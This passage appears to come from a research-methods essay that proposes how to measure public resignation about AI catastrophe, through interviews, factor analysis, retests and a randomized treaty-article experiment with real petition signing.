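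The newest tests record reactions in more detail by having people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each moment of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which covers focus groups from July and August 2026, recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, and ending with catastrophe. A resigned person might turn the dial all the way up at a warning she already believed, then do nothing about it.

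Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using donation and membership records in future research. Researchers could also easily add a few questions about whether governments, companies or the public could prevent a catastrophe.

### From interviews to an experiment

Researchers would start with perhaps 30 interviews, and should include people who once campaigned about AI and stopped. Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026) offer a partial model in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, which develops the idea of "AI resignation" from workshops with German high school students. The students described AI as inevitable and felt they had little power over the future. Some had set limits on their screen time, kept overriding them, and blamed themselves. This pattern is closer to helplessness than to fatalism, and it isn't about catastrophe. An interviewer would have to ask such a student separately whether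 she thought governments could control AI.

The next step is factor analysis in two samples of about 400 people each, one to find the factors and one to confirm them. Both samples must include many people who expect a catastrophe. If items about personal influence and items about governments formed a single factor, the scale would have failed to separate two beliefs that a measure of resignation must distinguish.

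Two weeks is probably a sensible gap before the retest, because a longer one mixes random error with people really changing their minds. Opinions about AI can change quickly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% during one event.

Comparing countries requires a test of measurement invariance as well as a good translation. People in small countries can reasonably doubt that their own government could do much about AI, so items about several governments acting together should be easier to compare across countries.

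Researchers could measure people's fatalism first, then invite the same people some weeks later to sign a petition or redirect a donation, in what looks like an unrelated survey. The delay makes people less likely to adjust their behavior to match their earlier answers. Participants would have to agree in advance to let researchers link the two surveys, and researchers would have to tell them the purpose afterward.

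Researchers need an experiment, not just a good follow-up study, to show that fatalism causes inaction. The experiment must change whether people think action works without changing their view of the danger. Existing experiments don't do this. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which political scientists told Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The dates hardly affected support for government responses, but the experiment didn't vary what people were told about whether anyone could deal with the threat.

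Johanna's experiment came closer. Her hopeful article described promising efforts to reduce the risk, and support for regulation was highest among people who read it, partly because they thought regulation would work better. But the three articles did not differ significantly in their effect on support. They also changed how large people thought the risk was, and the frightening article raised the share who called it extremely high from 2% to 9%.

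A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same description of the danger. A randomly chosen half would then read about how governments could enforce a treaty on AI, and the other half would read a neutral text of the same length. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found, in a study of 1,794 people in three countries, that reading any of several stories about AI risk increased concern, so both groups need the same description.

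The treaty article could still make a catastrophe seem less likely, since a reader who learns that treaties work may expect governments to sign one. To account for this, researchers can ask participants to estimate the chance of catastrophe both if governments do nothing more and if they sign the treaty. Suppose both groups put the chance without a treaty at 60%, but people who read the article put the chance with one at 20%, while the rest put it at 45%. The article would then have changed readers' belief about how well a treaty would work without changing how dangerous they think AI is.

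Everyone would then get the chance to sign a real petition for a treaty. To detect a rise in signing from 25% to 30%, each group would need about 1,250 people who expect a catastrophe. If 22% of adults expect one, the researchers would have to screen more than 11,000.

The article might also raise signing by cheering people up or by making a treaty more familiar. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight ways of persuading people to sign, including giving information about the impact of acting, and all eight raised signing by 16 to 24 points. So a rise in signing wouldn't prove that resignation had been the obstacle. But if people came to believe that a treaty would work and still didn't sign, resignation probably wasn't what stopped them.
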